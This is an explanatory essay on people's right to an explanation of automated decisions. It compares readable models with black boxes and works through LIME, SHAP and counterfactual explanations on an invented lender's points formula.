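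To contest a decision, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it, and sometimes a general explanation is enough. To detect welfare fraud, the Australian government used an algorithm that spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. It sent false debt notices to people with seasonal or insecure work, who earned a lot in some fortnights and nothing in others. After public campaigns publicized the method, people could correct mistakes without knowing exactly how the algorithm had handled their own case.

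Explanations cost money, and a cheaper, simple one may leave out what a person needs. Few people can use a detailed explanation, and tailoring one to each person would heavily burden decision-makers. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules, along with free experts who help people use it. People lacked such help when Indiana automated welfare eligibility. They received notices that they had failed to cooperate, but no longer had a caseworker to ask which paper or signature was missing.

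Other philosophers doubt that there is such a right. *No right to an explanation* argues that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. Vredenburgh herself makes the duty to explain depend on circumstances. An explanation is of little use without a way to appeal, and a personal explanation of one lender's rule matters less if other lenders use different rules. Sometimes giving people more ways to get what they need is better than advising them on how to satisfy a single gatekeeper.

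### Bringing unfair grounds to light

Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh uses the case to show why evidence alone is not enough, since most people without a lawyer in the family would not have known what to do with the test result. A job applicant who learns that her credit score counted against her is also unlikely to know that the employer treats it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this use of it is doubtful.

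An explanation that serves this purpose must therefore include the reason each factor counts. The invented lender would have to explain why an applicant loses four points for having lived at her address only a short time.

The board also has to look beyond individual refusals. Everyone with a short time at their address loses four points, but this changes the outcome only for people with a low income and a clean payment record, who drop from 50 to 46 and lose the loan. People with no other mark drop from 60 to 56 and still get the loan, and the lender refuses people with a missed payment anyway. In effect, the lender demands a settled address from poorer applicants but not from richer ones. The board could not see this from an individual explanation, because everyone with the mark loses the same four points.

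Some unfairness shows up only in statistics. American employment regulators use a rule of thumb that a hiring procedure is suspect if it selects members of a protected group at less than about 80 percent of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose the lender approved 60 percent of applicants over thirty and 42 percent of younger ones, a ratio of 70 percent. A board that borrowed the rule would ask the lender to justify its formula, even though the formula doesn't use age.

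### Respect for the person

An explanation can matter even to someone who cannot act on it. If the applicant is about to move abroad and will never apply again, she may still think that a lender that judges her owes her its reasons, because she can understand and respond to them. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) is sceptical of many demands for transparency but accepts that people can value it for its own sake, as a "right to know".

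The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a political version of this argument. He holds that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, according to *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, MINT Lab's notice about his paper. This applies more clearly to a welfare office than to one small lender among many. In medicine, Bjerring and Busch foresee in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that doctors will have a duty to follow systems that outperform them. If doctors cannot understand a system's reasoning, they will find it hard to discuss with patients how its advice fits what those patients care about.

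An explanation that respects the applicant needs less detail than one that helps her plan. It can leave out the points, but it must be honest. She needs the lender's real reasons, in words addressed to her, and someone who will read her reply. A kind but false reason would disrespect her even if it did her no other harm.

### Accuracy without explanation

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that demanding explanations in medicine can lead to deaths. We expect experts to explain their recommendations because in some fields they can. Structural engineers, for example, know why an arch bears its load. London thinks doctors often rely on evidence that a treatment works without knowing why it does. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and after half a century of prescribing lithium they are still unsure how it steadies mood.

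Persuasive explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one trial, which the researchers stopped early, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were more likely to develop the disease and to die than those who did not.

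London concludes that where the underlying causes are poorly understood, hospitals should choose the system that performs best in careful tests. If they choose a less accurate system because it is easier to understand, and it misses more cases of a disease, patients suffer. He calls a general preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" if patients gain nothing else in return.

A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as low-risk. They did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Rich Caruana and his colleagues preferred a less accurate but readable model, in which they could correct the figure for asthma. This example seems to count against London, but he replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. He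 wants regulators to limit each system to tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as they approve drugs for specific conditions. Someone still has to notice a pattern like the one for asthma to see that a system is unsuited to a task, and that is harder with a black box.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. This preference alone, they argue, gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems, because even a highly accurate system doesn't help patients if their doctors ignore it.

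London's argument applies only partly to lending. Patients and hospitals both want a correct diagnosis, whereas accurate predictions of default mainly protect the lender. The lender also cannot fully test its model's accuracy, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Even excellent accuracy across thousands of cases does not help a person whose payment the lender wrongly recorded as missed. A lender that relies on the argument must first show that its black box is more accurate than a readable model, which is far from certain.

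### Whether we ask more of machines than of people

Human loan officers cannot fully explain their decisions either. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who says that human credit checkers decide largely on how much they like an applicant in the first few seconds. A judge may decide what outcome is fair and then look for a precedent. Prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors. Listeners do not always examine the reasons they hear. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people were more willing to let someone go ahead of them at a photocopier if the person added "because I have to make copies", even though this explained almost nothing.

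Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can explain a thing's behaviour by its physics, by its design, or by the beliefs and desires we attribute to it. We usually explain people's decisions by their beliefs and desires. For example, we might say that Mary stayed at home on Saturday because she wants to buy a house and had spent too much the week before, without mentioning her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues argue that explanations of machines should work at a comparable level, for instance by stating how much each factor counted or what would have had to be different to change the decision. They support some form of right to explanation, but they object to demands to inspect a system's inner workings, because no human decision-maker could meet a similar demand and enforcing it might keep better systems out of use.

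The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports a similar argument from a team of researchers, who warned that holding more accurate algorithms to higher standards of transparency than less accurate people might harm social welfare. The magazine points out that this argument depends heavily on the algorithms being more accurate, which someone would have to show for hiring, healthcare and punishment.

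In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that machines may be as transparent as people but denies that this is good enough. Human minds developed slowly and in similar conditions, so the hidden processes behind our decisions are fairly uniform and we know roughly how they go wrong. AI systems change fast, and their makers train them on very different data for very different goals. Hill worries that they will discriminate in new ways and that we will miss it because the reasons they give sound acceptable. He sees no double standard here, because he would hold people to the same higher standard if they were equally varied and unpredictable.

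Hill's reply is strong when applied to a neural network whose behaviour in unusual cases nobody has explored, but much weaker for the invented formula, which is more predictable than any loan officer.

Engineers can also inspect and redesign a machine in ways they can't with a person, and sometimes the details of the design matter. The Boeing aircraft on Lion Air Flight 610 had an automatic stability system that relied heavily on one sensor. The sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down, and 189 people died. Investigators needed to know why a single faulty sensor could have that effect. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply would explain very little. The applicant has no use for this kind of detail about her loan, but the people who check the system on her behalf may need it.

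### Justification in place of explanation

Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that technical explanations fail consumers even when available. The methods mainly help developers find faults in their models. When researchers showed lawyers texts in which software had marked the passages that mattered most, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret them. A bank that sends customers material of this kind formally complies with the law without helping them understand the decision, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

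Górski instead proposes "justifiable AI", under which a bank would give customers a justification for a decision rather than an account of how its system reached it. We expect a judge to give reasons for her judgment, not to report which neurons fired or how her mind wandered during the case. She also cannot simply say that an expert witness decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank should likewise set out the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and an argument that leads from them to the decision, rather than simply point to a score. He finds support for this in the EU's consumer credit directive.

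We can test the proposal on the invented lender. Suppose a man has a low income and a short time at his address but has never missed a payment. He scores 46. From a faithful explanation, he would learn that he would have got the loan without the four points for his address. The lender may be unable to defend a rule under which it refuses him for moving recently but approves richer people who have also just moved. He can challenge that rule only if he knows about it, and he learns about it from the technical account.

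Now suppose the lender only has to justify its decision. It could write:

> We have a duty to lend responsibly. Your income leaves little room for unexpected expenses, so we cannot be confident that you would manage the repayments.

This argument is reasonable and may all be true, but the letter leaves out the one fact that made the difference, which is how long the applicant has lived at their address. The lender approves people with the same income who have lived at theirs for longer.

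The comparison with judges also fails here. In many legal systems, a judge's published reasons constrain later decisions, and a higher court can overturn a judgment that those reasons do not support. The lender's letter has no effect on its formula, which will keep subtracting four points. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has warned that people who have to be transparent conceal their actual reasons and invent others for the public, an argument that Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* develops. A duty to justify decisions without revealing how they were made would encourage this behavior.

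Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, but he admits that the results might only seem convincing, since such models sometimes present false information as fact. He hopes to support them with logical rules that state what experts know about how the system works.

Under Górski's proposal, staff could still use the technical methods to find out how a system works and then put the results into a form that customers can act on. The proposal is convincing if it means adding a justification to a faithful explanation, but not if the justification replaces the explanation. A reviewer can check whether the justification matches the explanation by applying the stated reasons to other cases. The lender does not refuse everyone with a low income, so a low income cannot be reason enough to refuse this man.

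### Questions for the system's owner

| Question | Argument behind it | An answer that should worry the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| What can a refused person do to succeed next time, and when? | Vredenburgh on planning | "We send everyone a list of their marks." |
| How can people find and correct an error, and who helps them? | Vredenburgh on accountability and free experts | "They can read our published method." |
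| Why does each factor count, and whose outcome does it change? | Bringing unfair grounds to light | "Time at address improved our predictions." |
| Are these your real reasons, and who reads the reply? | Respect for the person | "Customers find this wording reassuring." |
| On what task and which people did you test the system, and against what alternative? | London on proven accuracy | "The supplier says it is highly accurate." |
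| What could your own staff explain about the same decision? | Zerilli and colleagues on equal standards | "Our loan officers never had to give reasons." |
| How does the system behave in unusual cases, and who can inspect its design? | Hill on unpredictable systems | "It gives a sensible reason every time." |
| If you applied the stated reasons to every applicant, would you get the same decisions? | The test of Górski's justifiable AI | "Our lawyers approved the letter." |

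## Choosing between a readable model and a black box

An organisation's choice of model determines much of what it can later explain. If the invented lender keeps its formula, staff can copy the reasons for a refusal directly from the calculation. If it buys a neural network, they will have to infer the reasons and may get them wrong. Lenders mostly use data that fit in a table, and a readable model is usually almost as accurate as a black box on such data. It may be much less accurate on images and free text.

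### Kinds of readable model

A points table, or scoring system, adds and subtracts whole numbers for a few facts about a case. The lender's formula becomes a points table if we write it out line by line:

| Item | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 60 | 60 |
| Low income | −10 | −10 |
| Missed payment | −15 | −15 |
| Less than two years at current address | −4 | −4 |
| Low income and missed payment together | −5 | −5 |
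| Total (approval at 50 or more) | | 26 |

The applicant can check this by hand. The middle column is a general explanation and the right-hand column is an individual one. Both are faithful because the lender calculates nothing else. If the missed payment is a mistake, she can cross out the two lines that depend on it and see that her total should have been 46.

People made points tables long before machine learning. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) mentions a 1928 model for predicting parole violations that gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". A readable model can be unfair, as this one was, but people can see the unfairness. PPC Land (2026) describes how a lender automatically refused a Finnish man a loan. He had to ask for an explanation to discover that he would have got it if he had been a woman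 or a native speaker of Swedish. If the lender had used a published points table, anyone could have seen this.

A decision tree asks a series of questions, and each answer leads to another question or to a decision. This tree makes the same decisions as the lender's formula for all eight kinds of applicant:

1. Has the applicant missed a payment? If so, refuse. If not, go to question 2.
2. Does the applicant have a low income? If not, approve. If so, go to question 3.
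3. Has the applicant lived at the current address for less than two years? If so, refuse. If not, approve.

The tree is quicker to use than the points table, but it gives no scores. The applicant in the example stops at question 1, so she has to go back and follow the other answer to learn what else counted against her.

A generalised additive model, or GAM, has one curve for each input. To score an applicant, staff find her value on each curve, read off the points and add them up. The lender's rule about addresses is a crude curve that jumps by four points at two years. With a smoother curve, someone who had lived at her address for 23 months might lose half a point rather than four. Some additive models also include a surface for certain pairs of inputs, much as the lender takes off extra points for a low income combined with a missed payment.

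A model that can be drawn may still be hard to read. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that popular methods often produce surfaces for pairs of inputs that are too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or check against what she knows. Koike's alternative restricts each surface to a simple hill shape. A model can also be too large to read. Rudin cites the finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, and complains that some methods produce 200 conditions where five would be as accurate.

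A training procedure can keep a model short by making it "pay" for each rule. It looks for the model with the lowest value of

share of past cases the model gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ (lambda) is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, the procedure adds a rule only if the rule reduces the share of errors by at least one percentage point. The best short model is hard to find because there are so many possible combinations of rules, but computers can now do it for some real datasets in under a minute.

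### The Dutch scale from readable to opaque

The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidelines on explaining automated decisions put models on a scale. At the readable end are systems with few rules, small regression models and small decision trees. The authority's example is a formula for house prices in Groningen, which PPC Land reproduces:

price = 100,000 + 5,000 × floor area in square metres

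A home of 80 square metres comes to €500,000, and each further square metre adds €5,000.

The authority uses three tests of whether a model is readable. Changes in an input should have proportionate effects on the output (linearity), an input should always push the output in the same direction (monotony), and only a few factors should interact (non-complexity). The invented lender's formula passes the second and third tests, because each mark can only lower the score and only two factors interact. It narrowly fails the first, because a missed payment lowers the score by 15 points for most people but by 20 for someone with a low income. The cut-off also makes the outcome change abruptly, so losing four points for a short time at an address changes the outcome only for some applicants.

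Systems with many rules, regression models with many variables and large decision trees are in the middle of the scale. The authority thinks organisations can make these transparent with extra work, and can sometimes make neural networks partially transparent. Opaque models are at the far end. They have many inputs and fail both the first test and the second. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) gives large neural networks as the example. The authority knows of no technique that explains such models well enough, so it wants organisations to determine, before deploying such a model, whether they can meet their legal duty to explain. It planned to publish its guidance later in 2026, according to the notice for its May workshop, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

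The three tests concern a model's structure, not the meaning of its inputs. A formula could pass all three, and an applicant could still learn nothing from it if its only input were "FEAT_1_V.0.1", a label the authority uses as an example of jargon.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, goes further than the Dutch authority. She thinks organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes.

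Her central argument is that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere. She defines an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were completely faithful, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the people in those cases cannot tell that their explanation is wrong.

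An imitation can also predict a system's outputs well while using different inputs. American courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so, as Rudin points out, a model could use race to predict the scores even if COMPAS itself did not use it.

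This argument is convincing against imitations, but some statements about a black box are exactly true. Suppose the lender used a neural network and told the applicant, "Without the missed payment you would have scored 46." Staff could check this by rerunning her application without the missed payment, but the statement could not replace the network. Rudin doubts that such counterfactual explanations are enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would help may differ from person to person.

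Rudin also worries about how people use complicated systems. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of defendants' files will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current offence, which judges are supposed to consider separately. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know it is left out, whereas they could see this with a readable model.

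As an alternative to COMPAS, Rudin presents three rules that a training procedure found in data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. According to Rudin, the rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. An ethics board could see how they use sex and age, and might well object.

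Rudin thinks companies prefer black boxes partly because they can charge for them, while anyone can copy a model made of three rules. Companies also may not suffer the consequences of a model's mistakes. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used a company's secret model that rated the air as good while people found their cars covered in ash. Outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong. Rudin considers a law that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate readable models were on the same task.

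### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Under either law, an organisation would have to know how accurate the readable alternative is. The comparison with COMPAS gives little guidance, because experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and Rudin herself notes that it would be readable if its owner published it. COMPAS was no better than three public rules, but the comparison does not show whether the best complex model would be.

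Rudin and her colleagues tried to predict failures in New York's electricity grid from inspection records, repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, different algorithms performed within 1 percent of each other. The team improved performance more by reading the results to find and correct errors in the data. Its most accurate models were short and readable. This is one project, by a researcher with a strong view on the question, but it shows that a readable model can also help its makers improve accuracy.

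*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that gradient-boosted decision trees generally do better than neural networks on tabular data. These models combine many small trees, each correcting errors left by earlier ones, so a person can read any one tree but can't follow how they all work together. Additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small tables.

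Some studies do find that readable models are less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks from drug research. Opaque combinations of models were more accurate than single decision trees and lists of rules, but the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model was limited. The review also cites a study of public policy that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

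In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 real datasets, which they believe is the most extensive comparison of such methods so far. For predicting quantities, such as a price, the best methods were usually the explainable boosting machine, a kind of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, there was no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics did little to indicate which method would do best, so a lender has good reason to try several. Because all sixteen methods were readable, the study does not show how much a black box would improve predictions. The researchers also deleted records with missing values, which are common in real loan files.

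Simplifying a readable model can also make it somewhat less accurate. On six tabular benchmarks, Koike's simpler surfaces were about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as the more irregular models that include pairs of features.

These results make it unlikely that a lender would lose much accuracy by choosing a readable model, but they can't rule out a loss that matters. A drop of one percentage point means 100 more wrong decisions for every 10,000 applicants. To find out how much accuracy it would lose, the lender has to train both kinds of model on its own data and compare them.

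### Images, free text and language models

A person can look at one column of a loan table, such as missed payments, and say what it means and why it might matter. But the brightness of one pixel in a photograph means almost nothing without the pixels around it. An additive model with a curve for every pixel would be easy to draw, but nobody could learn anything from the curves, and the model would probably recognise very little. Text has the same problem, because a word like "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Neural networks do well on images and text because they can use how the pixels or words are arranged.

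Rudin accepts that neural networks have a large advantage in recognising images, but she thinks engineers can still make them somewhat readable without losing accuracy, for example by having a system compare a new case with past ones. This could help people spot errors like one in a medical system, where a network picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. Highlighting the parts of an image that a network uses can also help, but it may not explain the network's answer. In one photograph Rudin shows, the highlights were nearly the same whether the proposed answer was a husky or a flute.

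Large language models are even less like a points table. A designer has no short list of inputs to assign points to, and no readable model can currently do the same range of work. Rudin's stricter law would therefore still allow the use of large language models for tasks that only they can do.

A lender can limit the damage by giving a language model only part of the task. If an applicant writes that her payment was late because of an error at her bank, the lender could use a language model to decide whether this counts as a missed payment, and then enter the answer in the points table. The table would show that the missed payment took 20 points off her score, including five for the combination with her low income, but not why the model counted the payment as missed. An employee could still read the letter and correct that one answer, whereas a language model that made the whole decision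 would leave no separate answer to correct.

### Arguments that a lawyer can attack

A lawyer may want reasons she can answer, as she would answer the other side in court. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, recommend systems that represent a dispute as a network of arguments that attack one another. The basic method comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. A set of arguments is acceptable if its members do not attack each other and if, whenever an outside argument attacks one of them, some member attacks it back.

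One of their examples is a driver who hits a pedestrian:

| Label | Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The driver is at fault. | D1 |
| P2 | The pedestrian is a child who does not understand traffic rules. | D2 |
| P3 | The driver had enough time to stop. | D3 |
| P4 | The driver was distracted. | D4 |
| P5 | The driver was speeding. | D1 |
| D1 | The pedestrian is at fault. | P1 |
| D2 | The pedestrian crossed on a red light. | P1 |
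| D3 | The pedestrian ran into the street unpredictably. | P1 |
| D4 | The driver reacted as well as he could. | P3, P4 |

No argument attacks P2 or P5, so both stand and defeat D2 and D1. The rest depends on whether the driver was distracted. If he was, D4 fails, so P3 stands and defeats D3, and the driver is at fault. If he reacted as well as he could, P3 fails, so D3 stands and defeats P1, and neither side has established that the other was at fault.

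Prajescu and Confalonieri decide for the pedestrian because that side has the larger set of arguments. But under Dung's method, the size of a set doesn't matter. A set qualifies if it is acceptable and adding any other argument would make it unacceptable. Two sets qualify here, one for each answer about the distraction, so the method leaves the case undecided. The lawyers can still see from the two sets which fact to dispute.

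More elaborate versions also record which arguments support each other, or rank the values behind them. In a dispute over an unauthorised card payment, for example, the customer may appeal to consumer protection and the bank to fairness. If the court ranks consumer protection higher, the bank's argument cannot defeat the customer's. Courts may rank these values differently, so someone has to justify the ranking.

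These systems need a lot of preparation because experts have to turn laws and facts into arguments and decide which attack which. If they forget that the street was unlit, the result may be wrong, and nothing in the network will show that the fact is missing. The published examples are invented cases, and Prajescu and Confalonieri leave tests with real courts to future work. They also go too far in claiming that people cannot challenge explanations based on rules or examples, since the applicant can challenge a points table by proving that she made the payment.

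A network of arguments is a faithful explanation only if the system used it to decide. If a neural network refused the loan and other software then assembled arguments for the refusal, the lawyer would be challenging a later justification rather than how the decision was made.

### Considerations for each choice

The case for a readable model is strongest when a decision can seriously harm someone, the data fit in a table and the person has a right to contest the result. With a readable model, staff can give the real reasons for a decision, find a wrong entry and take account of facts the model leaves out. The main drawback is the work involved. Someone who knows the field has to choose meaningful inputs, and many organisations lack analysts with the right training. Billa and colleagues also found that methods designed to produce short models took significantly longer to train. Rudin thinks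 this effort is small compared with the harm from a flawed model in a high-stakes decision.

Companies also fear that people will game a published rule. Rudin answers that in a well-designed system, people can raise their score only by improving what it measures. That argument holds for missed payments, since the lender wants people to pay on time. It holds less well for time at an address, as the earlier example of the old lease shows.

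A black box is easier to defend when the inputs are images or free text, or when mistakes do little harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, notes that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements. A black box may also be right for a high-stakes task if careful tests show that it is much more accurate and the people affected by its decisions benefit from the added accuracy, as in London's medical examples.

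The invented lender has three yes-or-no inputs and could hardly justify a black box. A real lender with hundreds of inputs might find that boosted trees predict defaults slightly better than a readable model. Before choosing them, it should check whether its staff can find the true reasons for some past refusals, because it will owe applicants those reasons whichever model it uses.

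## Explaining a black-box decision from the outside

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network that gives exactly the same scores. The lender's staff can no longer find the reasons for a refusal in the calculation, but they can still change an applicant's details and see how her score changes. This lets them produce counterfactual explanations, like the lender's earlier letter to the applicant, and *attributions*, which give each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. We know the formula, so we can check both kinds of explanation against it.

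### LIME: a simple model of similar cases

A black box may be too complicated to describe as a whole, but a simple model can often match its behaviour on cases that resemble the one in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, turned this idea into a method called LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It works with any kind of model because it uses only inputs and outputs. For the refused applicant, the steps would be:

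1. Create artificial versions of her by removing some of her marks.
2. Run each version through the network and record its score.
3. Give each version a weight, which is larger the more it resembles her.
4. Find the linear model, with one number per mark, that best reproduces the scores, counting errors on heavily weighted versions most.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g with the lowest value of

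sum over all versions z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², plus Ω(g)

where f(z) is the black box's score for version z, g(z) is the simple model's score and π(z) is the weight. Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the explanation short, for example by ruling out models that use more than a set number of inputs.

Three marks allow only eight versions, so we can use them all. Suppose that each mark we remove halves the weight:

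| Marks left | Network's score | Weight | Simple model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 26 | 1 | 26.6 |
| Missed payment, short time at address | 41 | 1/2 | 39.9 |
| Low income, short time at address | 46 | 1/2 | 44.9 |
| Low income, missed payment | 30 | 1/2 | 30.6 |
| Short time at address | 56 | 1/4 | 58.2 |
| Missed payment | 45 | 1/4 | 43.9 |
| Low income | 50 | 1/4 | 48.9 |
| None | 60 | 1/8 | 62.2 |

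The best simple model starts at 62.2 points and takes off 13.3 for low income, 18.3 for the missed payment and 4 for the address. It is slightly wrong everywhere because the lender takes off five extra points when low income and a missed payment occur together, and a linear model can only spread those points over the two separate deductions.

How LIME spreads the points depends on how much weight each version gets. If all eight versions count equally, low income takes off 12.5 points and the missed payment 17.5. If versions with more than one mark removed get almost no weight, the figures approach 15 and 20. Whoever runs LIME has to choose this setting, and nothing about the applicant or the network determines the right choice. With many inputs, LIME also has to draw its artificial cases at random, so two runs can give different results. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed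 that fitting the simple model introduces several sources of uncertainty, which a reader cannot see in the finished numbers.

Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledged two other limits. If the black box behaves irregularly even among very similar cases, there may be no linear model that fits it. An explanation can also fail because it is written in the wrong terms. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for instance, a list of important patches in the picture won't reveal that the colour was the reason.

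LIME can still be useful for finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It correctly classified 94 percent of messages it had not seen before. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. An engineer can tell from this that the model will probably fail elsewhere. Whether the word's weight is 13.3 or 12.5 hardly matters for that purpose.

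### SHAP: sharing out the score

An applicant who reads that she lost 13.3 points may expect the numbers to add up to her score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a method that guarantees they do. SHAP is based on *Shapley values*, which game theory uses to divide a team's earnings among its members.

The contribution of a member often depends on who is already there. In the loan, low income takes off 10 points if the applicant has a clean payment record and 15 if she has missed a payment. The Shapley value averages over all the orders in which the marks could join. For a mark i, it is

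φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of marks, |S| is the number of marks in the set S, and v(S) is the score of someone with only those marks. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to it, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is defined as 1. The fraction in the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the marks in S come before i.

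For low income, there are four sets to consider:

| Marks already present | Share of orders | Change when low income joins | Share × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 60 to 50, or −10 | −3.33 |
| Missed payment | 1/6 | 45 to 30, or −15 | −2.5 |
| Short time at address | 1/6 | 56 to 46, or −10 | −1.67 |
| Both | 1/3 | 41 to 26, or −15 | −5 |
| Total | | | −12.5 |

The same calculation gives −17.5 for the missed payment and −4 for the address. The three contributions sum to −34, which takes the score from 60 points to the applicant's 26. The two marks that interact each account for half of the five extra points.

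Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given definition of a missing input, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the contributions add up to the model's output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input counts for more. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee the first or third condition. In the example above, LIME's simple model gives the applicant 26.6 points.

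The exact calculation soon requires a lot of computation, because each additional yes-or-no input doubles the number of scores needed, so software usually estimates the Shapley values. One version, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's procedure with weights chosen to recover them. To reduce computation, the estimates commonly assume that inputs are independent of each other. The software may then combine one person's age with another's employment history and score a 19-year-old who has worked for 30 years. The network's score for this impossible applicant affects the explanation.

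### The choice of reference

We have so far compared the applicant with someone who has no marks against her. SHAP always needs some such reference, because a model cannot usually run with an input left blank. To "remove" the low income, the software has to enter another income. A different reference changes the contributions although the network, the applicant and her score stay the same:

| Reference | Reference score | Low income | Missed payment | Short time at address | Applicant's score |
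|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with no marks | 60 | −12.5 | −17.5 | −4 | 26 |
| Applicant with low income only | 50 | 0 | −20 | −4 | 26 |
| Average applicant, if half have each mark independently of the others | 44.25 | −6.9 | −9.4 | −2 | 26 |

If the reference person also has a low income, swapping one income for the other changes nothing, so the missed payment accounts for all five extra points. Lundberg and Lee start from the model's average output, as in the last row.

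Each row is the answer to a different question, because each uses a different reference as the foil in a contrastive explanation. Income is part of the answer to "Why did I get 26 when someone with a clean file gets 60?" but not to "Why did I get 26 when other people on low incomes get 50?" Both answers are correct. But if the lender writes only "Your income contributed 0 points", the applicant will conclude that a higher income would not have helped her score, when it would have raised it from 26 to 41.

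Attributions also mislead people who use them to work out what to change. Without the missed payment, the applicant would score 46, not the 43.5 suggested by its contribution of −17.5 with the first reference. An average over all orders rarely equals the effect of one particular change. That effect can be found by making the change and looking at the new score.

### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining a decision by describing a change that would have led to a different one. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and that it would have offered her the loan if she had earned £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and change the result next time, and argued that none of these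 aims requires an account of the system's internal logic. They suggested that lenders could give counterfactuals after both approvals and refusals, whether or not the GDPR required an explanation.

There are usually many changes that would reverse a decision, so the method searches for a small one. It looks for an altered applicant x′ that solves

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

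where x is the real applicant, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, y′ is the desired score and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two applicants. The first part penalises missing the desired score and the second penalises large changes. The software raises λ step by step, so that missing the score costs more and more, until it finds an altered applicant who comes close enough.

Everything depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and her co-authors suggest

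d(x, x′) = sum over inputs k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is a typical person's distance from the middle value of input k. A change of £1,000 in income then counts for little if incomes vary widely. The measure also favours answers that change few inputs, which are easier to read.

Their experiments show how much the choice of measure matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, and then looked for changes that would give a student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With a simple squared distance, the nearest result had an exam score of 45.9 and an impossible grade average of −1.6. For the same student and network, the measure above kept the grades and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

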